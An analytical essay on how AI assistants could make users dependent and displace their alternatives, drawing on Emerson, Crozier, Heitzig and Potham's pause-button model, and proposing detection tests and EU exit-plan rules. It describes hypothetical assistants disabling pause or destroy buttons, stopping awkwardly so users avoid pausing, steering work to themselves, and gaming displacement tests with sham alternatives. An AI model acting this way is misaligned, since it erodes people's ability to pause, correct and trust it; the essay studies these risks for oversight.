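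Researchers could still use short outages to test whether backups are decaying, by comparing outages over several years. They could follow people who have used ChatGPT since 2023 and measure how much work each person lost per hour of outage in each year. Tracking the same people, and comparing years in which they used ChatGPT about equally, would keep growth in use from looking like decay. A rising loss would then suggest that their other ways of working had deteriorated. The researchers would also have to record who opened another chatbot during each outage, because easier access to competitors could keep losses low even as people stopped using every alternative to AI.

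## Indispensability and resistance to being paused

Ana may sometimes want to pause her assistant on purpose, for example to check the accounts after a supplier tells her she has paid him twice. A pause leaves her with the same fallback as an outage of the same length, so if her backups have decayed, stopping an assistant she suspects of making mistakes is also more disruptive. Under some rewards, the decay could also give the assistant a reason to prevent her from stopping it.

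### Power that comes from dependence

Sociologists linked being needed to having power long before AI assistants existed. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relationship between two parties, each a person or a group, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without saying over whom. B depends on A more if B cares a great deal about goals that A helps B reach, and less if B could reach those goals some other way. The harder or more expensive the alternative, the less it reduces B's dependence. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A.

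Emerson illustrated this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, even if none of the children understood what was happening. B would say yes to A's proposals more often, and A would gradually notice.

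The indispensability of Ana's assistant resembles dependence in Emerson's sense, since both compare what she has now with what she could get elsewhere. But his definition also includes how much she wants each outcome, which a count of bits doesn't measure. If the four outcomes that only the assistant can deliver are minor conveniences, losing them would hardly bother her, and controlling them gives nobody much power over her. If one of them is paying her staff, the same one bit of indispensability gives whoever controls the assistant a great deal of power over her.

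Emerson listed four changes that would restore the balance. Ana could lose interest in what the assistant provides, find other sources for it, become a customer the company is anxious to keep, or join other shopkeepers so that the company has to deal with them as a group. Displacement by the assistant removes the second option. Emerson distinguished all four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party's values change so that giving in hurts less. For example, Ana might decide that an occasional double payment doesn't matter, which would make her feel better about the arrangement but leave her just as dependent on it.

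Emerson reported that, in experiments testing parts of the theory, people conformed less to a group when other groups accepted them. This supports the part of the theory that concerns Ana, that someone with other options finds it easier to refuse. The experiments studied small groups of people, so they can't show how software behaves.

### What the stronger party has to want

In Emerson's account, an imbalance can develop without anyone aiming for it. But power becomes visible only when the stronger party wants something the weaker party would rather refuse, and demands it.

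The French sociologist Michel Crozier gave motive a larger role. His fieldwork covered several factories of the state tobacco monopoly and a postal cheque centre in Paris, according to *Michel Crozier's Long March*. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he described workplaces where rules fixed everyone's tasks in detail and promotion depended on seniority and competitive examinations. Supervisors could do little to reward or punish their subordinates, so they lost most of their power over them. Power then developed around whatever the rules left uncertain.

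A machine breakdown is a good example of such uncertainty. Rules can assign workers to machines but can't determine when a broken machine will run again. If only one group of workers knows how to repair the machines, everyone whose work has stopped needs that group's goodwill, whatever its official rank. The group would lose this advantage if it wrote a repair manual.

Crozier assumed that people in an organisation each pursue their own strategy. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, explains that researchers reconstruct this strategy from people's behaviour, and that people are rarely conscious of it themselves. Still, the strategy serves their interests. A human bookkeeper who wants to keep her job has a reason to arrange Ana's accounts so that nobody else can follow them, even if she never thinks of it that way.

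An assistant has no wages or career to protect, but the company that sells it earns more if Ana can't leave. The company is also the one that can make demands on her, such as a higher price. Training could still give the assistant something that works like the bookkeeper's motive. If making itself hard to replace happened to be followed by higher reward, training would reinforce that behaviour even if the assistant had no wish to survive.

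An assistant could also resist being switched off even if it had nothing like self-interest. If it is rewarded according to how much power its user has, and the user can do less while it is off, then staying on increases its reward. Heitzig and Potham worked out when this would lead a robot to disable its own off switch.

### A pause button and a destroy button

They consider one robot and one person. The person has y bits of power over the rest of the world while the robot is active, but only x bits while it is paused or destroyed. In the terms used for Ana, x is the person's fallback power and y − x is the robot's indispensability.

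The robot can enable or disable two buttons while it is running. One pauses the robot until the person presses the button again, and the other destroys the robot. The robot expects the person to choose a pause with probability p whenever that is possible, and destruction with probability q. In effect, a robot with only the pause button enabled expects to spend a share p of its time paused.

Each enabled button also adds one bit to the person's power, because Heitzig and Potham treat "the robot is paused" and "the robot is running" as two outcomes the person might want to choose between. With only the pause button enabled, the person therefore has y + 1 bits while the robot runs and x + 1 bits while it is paused.

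Under their Proposition 10, the robot disables the destroy button for most values of these quantities. It leaves the pause button available unless p, q or the gap y − x is too large. Destruction is worse than a pause because it leaves the person with x bits permanently. The robot places no value on its own survival in this calculation and protects itself only because the person could do less without it.

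The robot may leave the destroy button available if it assigns a very low probability to the person pressing it, or if it discounts the future heavily. With Ana's figures (y = 3, x = 2, a 20% chance of a pause and a discount factor of 0.99), Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power implies that the robot leaves the button available only if the chance that she would destroy it is below about 0.2% per step.

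The decision about the pause button is a trade-off. Enabling it gives the person an extra bit at every step, but costs y − x bits whenever the robot is paused. A robot that simply averaged the bits over time would enable the button if

p(y − x) < 1.

The proof in Heitzig and Potham's appendix reaches nearly the same condition when x and y are both large. But their formula for long-term power doesn't average bits. With the settings used earlier, a moment with k certain outcomes costs 1/k. A robot that used this formula and looked far ahead would enable the pause button only if

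p(2^(y − x) − 1) < 1.

The difference arises because the proof uses y^α, where α is a negative constant, while the formula implies 2^(αy). In both versions, a larger gap makes the robot less willing to be paused, but its willingness falls at different rates.

| Gap between power with and without the robot | Highest chance of a pause, averaging bits | Highest chance of a pause, long-term formula |
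|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any | Any |
| 2 bits | 50% | 33% |
| 3 bits | 33% | 14% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |

In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, the gap is 10 bits and the robot allows pausing up to a probability of roughly one in eleven. But by their formula for long-term power, it should start disabling the pause button at a probability of about one in a thousand.

### What displacement adds

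Displacement, which Heitzig and Potham don't analyse, affects both quantities in their trade-off. The gap between them widens because removing Ana's alternatives lowers x and spending the freed time and money on something new raises y.

As a simplified example of how displacement and pausing interact, suppose that Ana pauses her assistant on 20% of afternoons, that the assistant's reward is her average number of bits, and that the pause button itself adds nothing to her power. With her alternatives in place, she averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 bits. If the assistant has replaced them with a ninth outcome, she gets 0 bits during a pause and averages 0.8 × 3.17 = 2.54. The last column adds the extra bit that Heitzig and Potham give to a person with a pause button.

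| What the assistant does | Average bits | Average bits, counting the button |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the alternatives and the pause button | 2.80 | 3.80 |
| Keeps the alternatives, disables the button | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Displaces the alternatives, keeps the button | 2.54 | 3.54 |
| Displaces the alternatives and disables the button | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Suppose first that the button adds nothing and the assistant can't disable it, perhaps because Ana's bank will cut off the assistant's access to her money whenever she asks. The assistant then does better by keeping her alternatives (2.80 bits) than by displacing them (2.54 bits). If it can disable the button, its best choice is to disable it and displace her alternatives, which gives 3.17 bits.

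Disabling the button and displacing Ana's alternatives each make the other more rewarding. Disabling the button gains 0.2 bits while Ana has her alternatives and 0.63 bits once they are gone. Displacing them loses 0.26 bits while the button works but gains 0.17 bits once it doesn't. A developer who tested for only one of these behaviours, with the other ruled out, could therefore underestimate how strongly the reward favours doing both.

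A secure pause deters displacement just as a breakdown does, and at the same threshold of 7.8% of afternoons. Pausing the assistant one fixed afternoon a week, or about 14% of afternoons, would be enough. Ana would lose some service but would have a regular reason to open her spreadsheet. As with breakdowns, the pauses would deter displacement only if the assistant expected them. If it could also cancel them, the schedule would give it another reason to do so.

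Counting the extra bit reverses the result, and keeping both the alternatives and the button becomes the best of the four, at 3.80 bits. A full bit means that being able to pause the assistant is worth as much as doubling the number of things Ana can do in her shop, but anything above 0.37 bits is enough. But the protection depends on how the designer lists Ana's possible goals. Listing only outcomes in the shop would remove it, possibly without the designer noticing.

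People usually want a pause button in case something goes wrong, so it is odd that the case for one should rest on this bonus. In Heitzig and Potham's set-up nothing goes wrong, and the person always has more power while the robot is running. The example changes if the assistant sometimes develops a fault that blocks everything Ana tries to do, leaving her with 0 bits until she pauses it. If her pauses fall exactly on the faulty afternoons, she still averages 2.8 bits with the alternatives and the button. Disabling the button now reduces that to 2.4 bits, or to 2.54 if the alternatives are removed too. The assistant should therefore leave the button and the alternatives alone, even with no bonus for the button.

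Some of her pauses will be false alarms. If she still catches every fault, keeping both the button and her alternatives remains the best choice as long as more than about 58% of her pauses are justified. Below that, disabling the button and displacing her alternatives gives the higher average. The assistant's willingness to be paused therefore depends on how good it thinks her judgement is. An assistant that is overconfident about its own work will class too many of her pauses as false alarms.

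Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot would sometimes refuse to be paused. They say this isn't clearly undesirable, because the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power as they measure it. Some cases support them. If the assistant controls the shop's freezer and Ana presses the pause button by accident, a refusal could save her stock. But the robot itself estimates how much power she would lose, and she may want to pause it because that estimate is wrong.

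A promise from the robot wouldn't settle the matter either. Heitzig and Potham prove that, if the person is perfectly rational and some other idealised assumptions hold, their robot would commit in advance to a particular way of behaving. But it would choose the behaviour it would have followed anyway, so if it would later disable the button in some situation, it has no reason to promise otherwise. A guarantee that covers those situations has to come from the designers, or from a switch that the robot can't reach.

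### When the alternatives have already gone

In this example, Heitzig and Potham's objective, with its extra bit for the button, gives an assistant no reason to displace Ana's alternatives. It can still give the assistant a reason to resist being paused if Ana loses those alternatives in some other way.

At first Ana's gap is 1 bit, and the assistant accepts any chance of being paused. If the accountant closes his practice, her fallback shrinks to two outcomes, the gap grows to 2 bits and, by the long-term formula, the assistant accepts a chance of up to 33%. Once the neighbour has moved away and the spreadsheet is out of date as well, the gap is 3 bits and the limit falls to 14%. If Ana still pauses the assistant 20% of the time, it now has a reason to disable the button, even though its reward and training have not changed.

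This calculation doesn't depend on how Ana lost her alternatives, so the assistant could still resist being paused even if an engineer had removed every incentive for it to displace anything. Making the assistant expect its own failure wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant couldn't keep the accountant in business if everyone else on the street had stopped using him.

Real assistants don't compute this formula, and the result depends on Ana pausing the assistant as often as before. That is doubtful, because losing her alternatives also changes how much a pause harms her.

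### Why an owner might leave it running

Suppose Ana suspects a fault that would cost her $2,000 if the assistant ran for another week. While she still has alternatives, a week without the assistant costs her $100 in extra work, so she should pause it if she thinks the chance of a fault is above 5%. Once the alternatives are gone, the same week costs her $600, and pausing makes sense only above 30%. If she puts the chance at 25%, she will now let the assistant keep running, and this will be the right choice in her position, even though the assistant has done nothing to stop her from pausing it.

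Ana's reluctance to pause the assistant also affects its incentive to resist. Suppose she paused it on 20% of afternoons when she had alternatives, and now pauses it on only 5%. With a gap of 3 bits, that is below the limit of 14%, so the assistant has no reason to disable the button. The button would then pass any test of whether it works, even though Ana can seldom do without the assistant long enough to press it. The assistant is most likely to resist when people depend on it heavily but keep pausing it, for instance because the decision belongs to a regulator or safety team that doesn't suffer the consequences.

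Cost reduction, in Emerson's sense, could make Ana even more reluctant. If she can't act on a suspicion, checking the accounts only upsets her, and she may stop checking. She would then keep thinking a fault was unlikely, whether or not there was one.

A company that considers pausing a model for all its customers faces a larger version of Ana's choice. If a week's pause would cost a million customers $100 each, they would lose $100 million in total. If they had all given up their alternatives, they would lose $600 million, and probably more, because the remaining accountants couldn't take them all at once. Each customer who gives up a backup makes it a little harder for the company to pause the model to protect the others. The company would lose revenue too, which gives it another reason to wait for stronger evidence.

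Customers can also press a company to keep a model running, as GPT-4o's users did with temporary success. But OpenAI was replacing an older product, not trying to stop a dangerous fault, so the episode is weak evidence that a company would give in if it believed the model was doing harm.

How an assistant stops also affects how willing people are to stop it. Crozier describes a form of strike in French public administration in which staff paralysed an office by following every rule to the letter. An assistant could obey a pause in much the same way. If Ana pauses it partway through paying thirty invoices and it stops instantly, it has done exactly what she asked, but she has to spend the afternoon working out which suppliers have been paid. After a few experiences like that, she would stop using the pause button. This could happen without anyone intending it, because developers may never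 have tested interrupting a batch of payments, or training may have rewarded assistants that users rarely paused.

Developers could instead have the assistant complete or reverse the payment it is working on, start no others, and leave a list of the remaining work that Ana or an accountant can use. If that reduced the cost of a week's pause from $600 to $300, Ana would have reason to stop the assistant at a 15% chance of a fault instead of 30%.

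## How displacement could be detected

Ana needs to find out that her alternatives are disappearing before a week's pause costs her $600 instead of $100. The easiest warning sign to watch is the share of her work that goes through the assistant, but this share rises whether the assistant is displacing her alternatives or is just better than they are.

### Why the share of use isn't enough

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The same sum works for control channels. Suppose Ana gives 50% of her tasks to the assistant, 20% each to the accountant and the spreadsheet, and 10% to the neighbour. The index is

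0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34.

Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of channels, here 2.9, which means her work is about as concentrated as if she split it equally among three channels. If the assistant's share grows to 85% and the others shrink to 5% each, the index rises to 0.73 and the effective number falls to 1.4.

A high index may not be cause for alarm. Ben and Carla, two other shopkeepers, both give their assistants 85% of their tasks and split the rest equally among three other channels, so both have an index of 0.73. Without his assistant, Ben could still reach seven of his eight outcomes, so his fallback power is 2.81 bits and the assistant's indispensability is only 0.19 bits. Carla could reach only two of her eight outcomes without her assistant, so her fallback power is 1 bit and the assistant's indispensability is 2 bits.

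Even Carla's result doesn't prove displacement, because she may have opened her shop last year and never had an accountant. Someone would have to show that her alternatives would be better if she had used a different assistant, or none. The comparison that Yang and colleagues used for bystanders also works for fallback power:

displacement = fallback power with a reference assistant − fallback power with the tested assistant.

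The result depends on what the tested assistant is compared with, and the random assistant from the grid experiments would not be a useful comparison in a shop. Suppose instead that researchers follow three groups of similar shopkeepers for two years. Those without any assistant end up with 2 bits of fallback power on average, those with an equally capable assistant trained on a different reward have 1.6, and those with the tested assistant have 1. Of the 1 bit lost with the tested assistant, 0.4 would have been lost with any assistant this good, and the other 0.6 come from something particular to the tested one. If both assistants run in the same app on the same terms, the company's pricing and export rules can't explain the 0.6-bit difference.

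### Planned withdrawal

The most direct way to measure fallback power is to take the assistant away. Researchers could do this on eight afternoons spread over a few months, without telling users the dates. Each afternoon, they would give each user a different ordinary task to finish by evening. Someone who finishes four of the eight tasks has about 2 bits of fallback power. Repeating the test every year would show whether fallback power was falling.

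Researchers need to withdraw the assistant because people's performance with it doesn't show how well they do without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with a game scored out of 64 discs. Players with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, and players without it averaged 21.5. When everyone played unassisted, the players who had been given help showed no reliable advantage. Those who had done better with help tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31), but this doesn't show that the help harmed anyone, because weaker players may have relied on the AI more. A questionnaire can't replace the withdrawal either, because players who had received help misjudged how they did alone, rating their success after the unassisted round higher than the other players rated theirs.

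In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants with AI help solved more of the first 12 problems than a control group and skipped fewer. After the researchers removed the AI, these participants solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. The paper notes that the assisted group in its first experiment may have started out weaker, because a screening step excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems but missed those who got the right answers from the AI. It describes a second experiment designed to deal with this. To avoid the same problem, a study of shopkeepers should test everyone before anyone receives the assistant.

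Both experiments measured skill over a short period, but Ana's fallback also includes her accountant and neighbour. In a longer study, repeated testing would affect the results, because someone who has to manage without the assistant on eight afternoons a year has a good reason to keep her spreadsheet current. To measure this effect, researchers could test one group only once, at the end of three years.

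The number of participants needed depends on how small a loss the researchers want to detect. If fallback power varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, the researchers would need about 30 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.6 bits, but about 250 per group to detect a difference of 0.2 bits.

### Offers of a rival

Withdrawing the assistant shows what people can do without it, but not whether they would leave it for something better. To find out, researchers could offer a randomly chosen group a free month with a competing assistant that independent experts had rated better at the group's usual tasks. If few people keep the competitor afterwards, they may be locked in to the old assistant, or they may disagree with the experts. Transferring notes from the old assistant to the new one for half the group would help separate these explanations. Based on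 the search-engine trials, researchers could also watch for people who keep the competitor only because they forget to switch back.

The diversion ratio, which competition authorities use to assess mergers, is useful for this kind of data. It estimates the fraction of customers lost by one firm after a price rise who would go to the other. If a firm would lose 100 customers and 60 of them would choose its merger partner, the ratio is 60%, and the firms are close competitors.

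Researchers could calculate diversion ratios for an assistant by paying a second group to stop using it for a month, without suggesting a replacement, and recording what happened to each task. The table gives invented results for two such trials.

| Where 100 tasks go | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant | 40 | 70 |
| Other people | 30 | 5 |
| The user's own tools | 20 | 5 |
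| Nobody does them | 10 | 20 |

A merger authority might find the fourth year reassuring because 70% of the work goes to direct competitors. The same figure is worrying for someone concerned about dependence on AI in general, especially if the competitors share a model or cloud service.

Diversion ratios can mislead because they record only where people chose to go. If competing assistants improved a lot between the two trials, people might stop turning to accountants who were still available. The trials also include only people who accept the payment, who are probably less dependent than those who refuse. Paying more would bring in some of those who refuse, which might change the ratios.

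### Paired prompts

Withdrawals and offers don't show whether the assistant helped close off alternatives. One way to examine the assistant's behaviour is to write pairs of requests that differ only in who should do the work.

Researchers could test for displacement by giving an assistant pairs of requests, with a human helper the better choice in one version and the assistant the better choice in the other. In one version, Ana has a tax dispute, and her accountant won a similar case last year and would charge $50. In the other, the dispute is routine and the accountant is away until after the deadline. Independent accountants confirm the better choice for each version in advance. An unbiased assistant should make about as many mistakes in one version as in the other. Suppose that over 200 pairs the assistant correctly recommends itself 98% of the time but correctly recommends the accountant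 only 80% of the time. The gap of 18 percentage points has a standard error of about three, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This test goes further than DarkBench's prompts on brand bias because experts have agreed on the right answer to each request.

Researchers could measure, in dollars, an assistant's bias towards doing a task itself instead of recommending a human, such as an accountant. They would choose a task that both do equally well and lower the accountant's fee in steps of $10. If the assistant recommends the accountant half the time only once he is $40 cheaper, the bias is $40. Researchers could then replace the accountant with another company's assistant to test whether the first assistant favours itself or AI in general.

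The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as training data with little information about what accountants do well. A good result is also inconclusive, because the assistant may recognise an artificial request, or give fair advice and then act differently when it controls Ana's email. So some of the tests should take place in a simulated shop, where the assistant has to send the file to the accountant and not just recommend him. Even an assistant that passes every test could put him out of business if it is better at most of his work and every shopkeeper on the street has a copy.

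### Monitoring the alternatives

An accountant may close for reasons that no single user's data would reveal, so someone also has to check on the providers themselves. Every three months, researchers posing as new clients could contact a sample of accountants, translators and software firms. They would record which were still open, which were taking clients, what they charged and how many days they took to reply. They could also send each one a file exported from the assistant and ask whether the recipient could open it.

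The number of accountants in a town can also fall because some retire or rents rise, so to detect displacement, researchers would have to compare towns where many people use the assistant with similar towns where few do.

Averages can also be misleading. Suppose a town has ten accountants, five charging $40 an hour and five charging $60. If four of the cheaper ones close, the average price rises from $50 to about $57, although nobody has raised their fee. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the remaining accountants were exploiting their customers. Following the same accountants over time avoids this mistake and shows who left.

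### Logs of what the assistant closed

An assistant that manages accounts leaves records of its actions. Records of cancelled accounts, revoked permissions and changed defaults matter most for detecting displacement. For each change, the log should show when the user last used the affected service, who proposed the change, who approved it and whether anyone reversed it.

Most of the subscriptions an assistant cancels are probably ones the user no longer needs. If 90% of the cancelled subscriptions had been idle for six months and hardly anyone signed up again, the assistant was saving people money. But if half had been in use that month and a fifth of the users signed up again within weeks, the developer should investigate. A company could also randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant and compare how often each version cancelled services that were still in use.

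The log must show which choices were the assistant's and which were the company's. If a software update moved everyone's payments to the company's own service, the model didn't choose that default, and retraining the model wouldn't reverse it. Ana's approval may not mean she considered a change, since she may have clicked "yes" to forty suggestions in a row without reading them.

An assistant's omissions are harder to detect than its actions. For example, it might stop sending an accountant the quarterly figures without cancelling his contract. A log that records only actions would show nothing unusual, so it should also list regular messages and payments that have stopped.

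### What each explanation predicts

"Superior service" in the table means that people simply prefer the assistant, and "active displacement" that the assistant's own behaviour reduces the alternatives.

| Test | Superior service | Ordinary lock-in | Active displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated withdrawal | Fallback falls no faster than with an equally good assistant | Fallback is steady, but a new assistant takes time to set up | Fallback falls faster than with an equally good assistant |
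| Offer of a rival | People move if the rival really is better | Few move until they get help with notes and accounts | People may move to the rival, but have ever fewer other places to go |
| Paired prompts | The assistant recommends the better option | The assistant recommends the better option | The assistant favours itself when another option is better |
| Monitoring | Some alternatives lose customers and close | Alternatives stay open but find it hard to win customers | Alternatives decline more than with an equally good assistant |
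| Logs | Users ask to cancel services they no longer need | Few unusual changes | The assistant closes services still in use, or lets them lapse |

These explanations can all apply to one product, and a better service can also displace alternatives. If the accountant closes in a town where the prompts and logs show nothing suspicious, his clients probably preferred the assistant. If he closes soon after the company drops an export format, that decision is the more likely cause. Biased answers would suggest that the model played a part, but wouldn't prove that anyone followed its advice.

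### What the tests cost and what they miss

Withdrawing the assistant is expensive for users. If losing it costs each person $50 an afternoon, eight afternoons for 500 people cost $200,000, not including any payments the researchers make. Some losses are also hard to compensate, such as a missed tax deadline or a lost customer. Researchers could leave out tasks with serious consequences, but a fallback matters most for those tasks.

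Tests that take the assistant away from a few scattered users can also overstate how well people could fall back on other help, because an accountant may have time for those few but not for everyone in a general outage.

A comparison between individuals can miss a market-wide decline. Suppose half the shopkeepers in a town, chosen at random, receive the assistant, and the accountant closes his practice because he has lost their business, so the other half lose him too. If everyone's fallback drops from 2 bits to 1, the difference between the groups is zero, and the researchers find no displacement. They can avoid this by assigning whole towns to have the assistant or not, but they would need many towns and the company's cooperation.

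Training an assistant to do well on the tests creates a different problem. If the reward counts Ana's surviving alternatives, the assistant might pay the accountant a small retainer and send him no work. It might save the spreadsheet every night to keep its date current, without correcting any prices. Before an expected withdrawal, it could do most of the next day's work in advance. Ana would then have alternatives in name only. This could happen without any system intending it, because training favours the easiest ways to raise the score.

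Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the test dates secret, reserving some tests that they never use in training, and checking that alternatives work, not just that they exist. Every few months, someone could pick one of Ana's alternatives at random and give it a real job to complete from start to finish. If the accountant had to complete a tax return with her current records, the assistant could pass most easily by keeping those records in a form he could use.

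### Exit plans for banks

Banks already face a version of this test under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to prepare for the loss of their technology suppliers. A firm that buys a service for a "critical or important" function must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service its clients receive. It must write an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house.

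Before signing a contract, the firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it already depends on the same supplier, or a closely connected one, for other critical services. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves. A clause like that would give Ana time to find another accountant if her assistant's company decided to close her account.

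The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) added more detailed rules. Firms must consider how concentrated their suppliers are and how easily they could move a service elsewhere. Article 10, which Advisera's *CDR 2024-1773 Article 10* reproduces, requires an exit plan for each contract. The plan must be realistic and feasible, and allow for long interruptions, failed service and unexpected termination.

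The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks. In a draft guide on cloud services, it distinguished continuity measures, which keep a service running in the short term, from exit plans, which secure it for the long term. An afternoon without her assistant therefore tests whether Ana can keep working in the short term, but not whether she could stop using it for good.

The same distinction limits what we can learn from banks' technical failures. In the Act's first year, financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About 29% started with a failure at an outside supplier, and two thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption. This suggests that firms handle short failures fairly well, but a bank that copes with an hour's outage may still be unable to replace the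 supplier.

Large banks' outside suppliers look hard to replace. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that at the end of 2023, 82% of the critical work that large banks outsourced was hard or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. The banks would also find 95% of it hard or impossible to bring back in-house, so at least 77% had neither option readily available. Half of the banks' outsourcing budget went to 30 suppliers.

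These figures are from a year before the Act applied, so they can't show whether it works. Later figures will need careful reading because banks rate their own contracts, as the ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025) explains. During 2023, the share of contracts that banks marked as impossible to substitute fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the share they marked as difficult to substitute rose from 67.2% to 73.7%. Some contracts may have become easier to replace, or some banks may have changed how they filled in the form.

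What supervisors have found since then is mostly about whether plans exist and are up to date:

- Tuominen (2026), in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks*, writes for the ECB that some banks lag behind on renegotiating contracts and on continuity planning. Cloud services grew from about 4% of banks' technology budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025.
- Slides by the consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) list findings from BaFin, the German supervisor, which include outdated or untested recovery plans.
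- Malta's supervisor found contracts that only partly contained the required terms, and some suppliers with no formal contract at all, according to Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026).

None of these findings concerns a bank that left a major supplier under its plan, but they suggest that a legal duty to plan an exit doesn't by itself produce a plan that works. The Act's phrase "sufficiently tested" doesn't clearly require a bank to test its plan by moving a service, so some banks might only discuss the plan in a meeting.

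A more demanding test could assume that a bank's main cloud supplier had closed, and examine how the bank would recover. The ECB (2024) ran a similar exercise with 109 banks, using a fictitious cyberattack that had got past every defence, and tested 28 of them more extensively. Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a review of whether banks could maintain or restore critical functions if a supplier stopped providing them. This review should produce better evidence than the banks' plans.

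Sometimes no bank can build the alternative alone. Denmark's central bank concluded that the country needed further measures to keep basic payments going if a critical company were unavailable for a long time. *Ensuring critical financial functions for society amid evolving cyber risks* (Storgaard, 2026) describes the central bank's proposal for emergency platforms for basic banking and a shared vault of customers' deposit data. A shopkeepers' association could do something similar on a small scale by paying an accountant to keep some time free for members whose AI assistants fail.

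### What users, developers and regulators can observe

Ana could run a small withdrawal test herself by switching the assistant off for an afternoon each quarter and using the spreadsheet and the accountant instead. She would learn more than the company can about whether they still work as a fallback, because its logs don't include her phone calls. But she can't tell whether thousands of other shopkeepers received the same advice, or whether the assistant would have recommended the accountant if she had phrased her question differently.

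The developer can run the paired prompts before each release, compare versions and read the logs, with safeguards for privacy. It can also tell which changes came from the company and which from the model. It can't easily see whether human helpers, such as accountants, are still available, and it has little commercial reason to look for evidence that its customers can't leave. Outside researchers would therefore need access to the logs and the freedom to publish what they found.

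If the law gives a regulator data on many companies' contracts, it can identify critical suppliers that no single company could identify from its own. Financial firms in the EU must keep a register of their technology contracts, and European authorities collected these registers in April and May 2025. By November they had used them to designate 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. In assessing a supplier, the authorities must consider, among other things, whether firms have any real alternative to it, even a partial one.

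A regulator could count the accountants serving small businesses who close their practices, and ask them where their clients went. It would get the answers late, perhaps years after the clients left. To find out whether an AI assistant had urged the clients to leave, the regulator would need logs from that time, which the assistant's provider may have deleted unless a rule required it to keep them.
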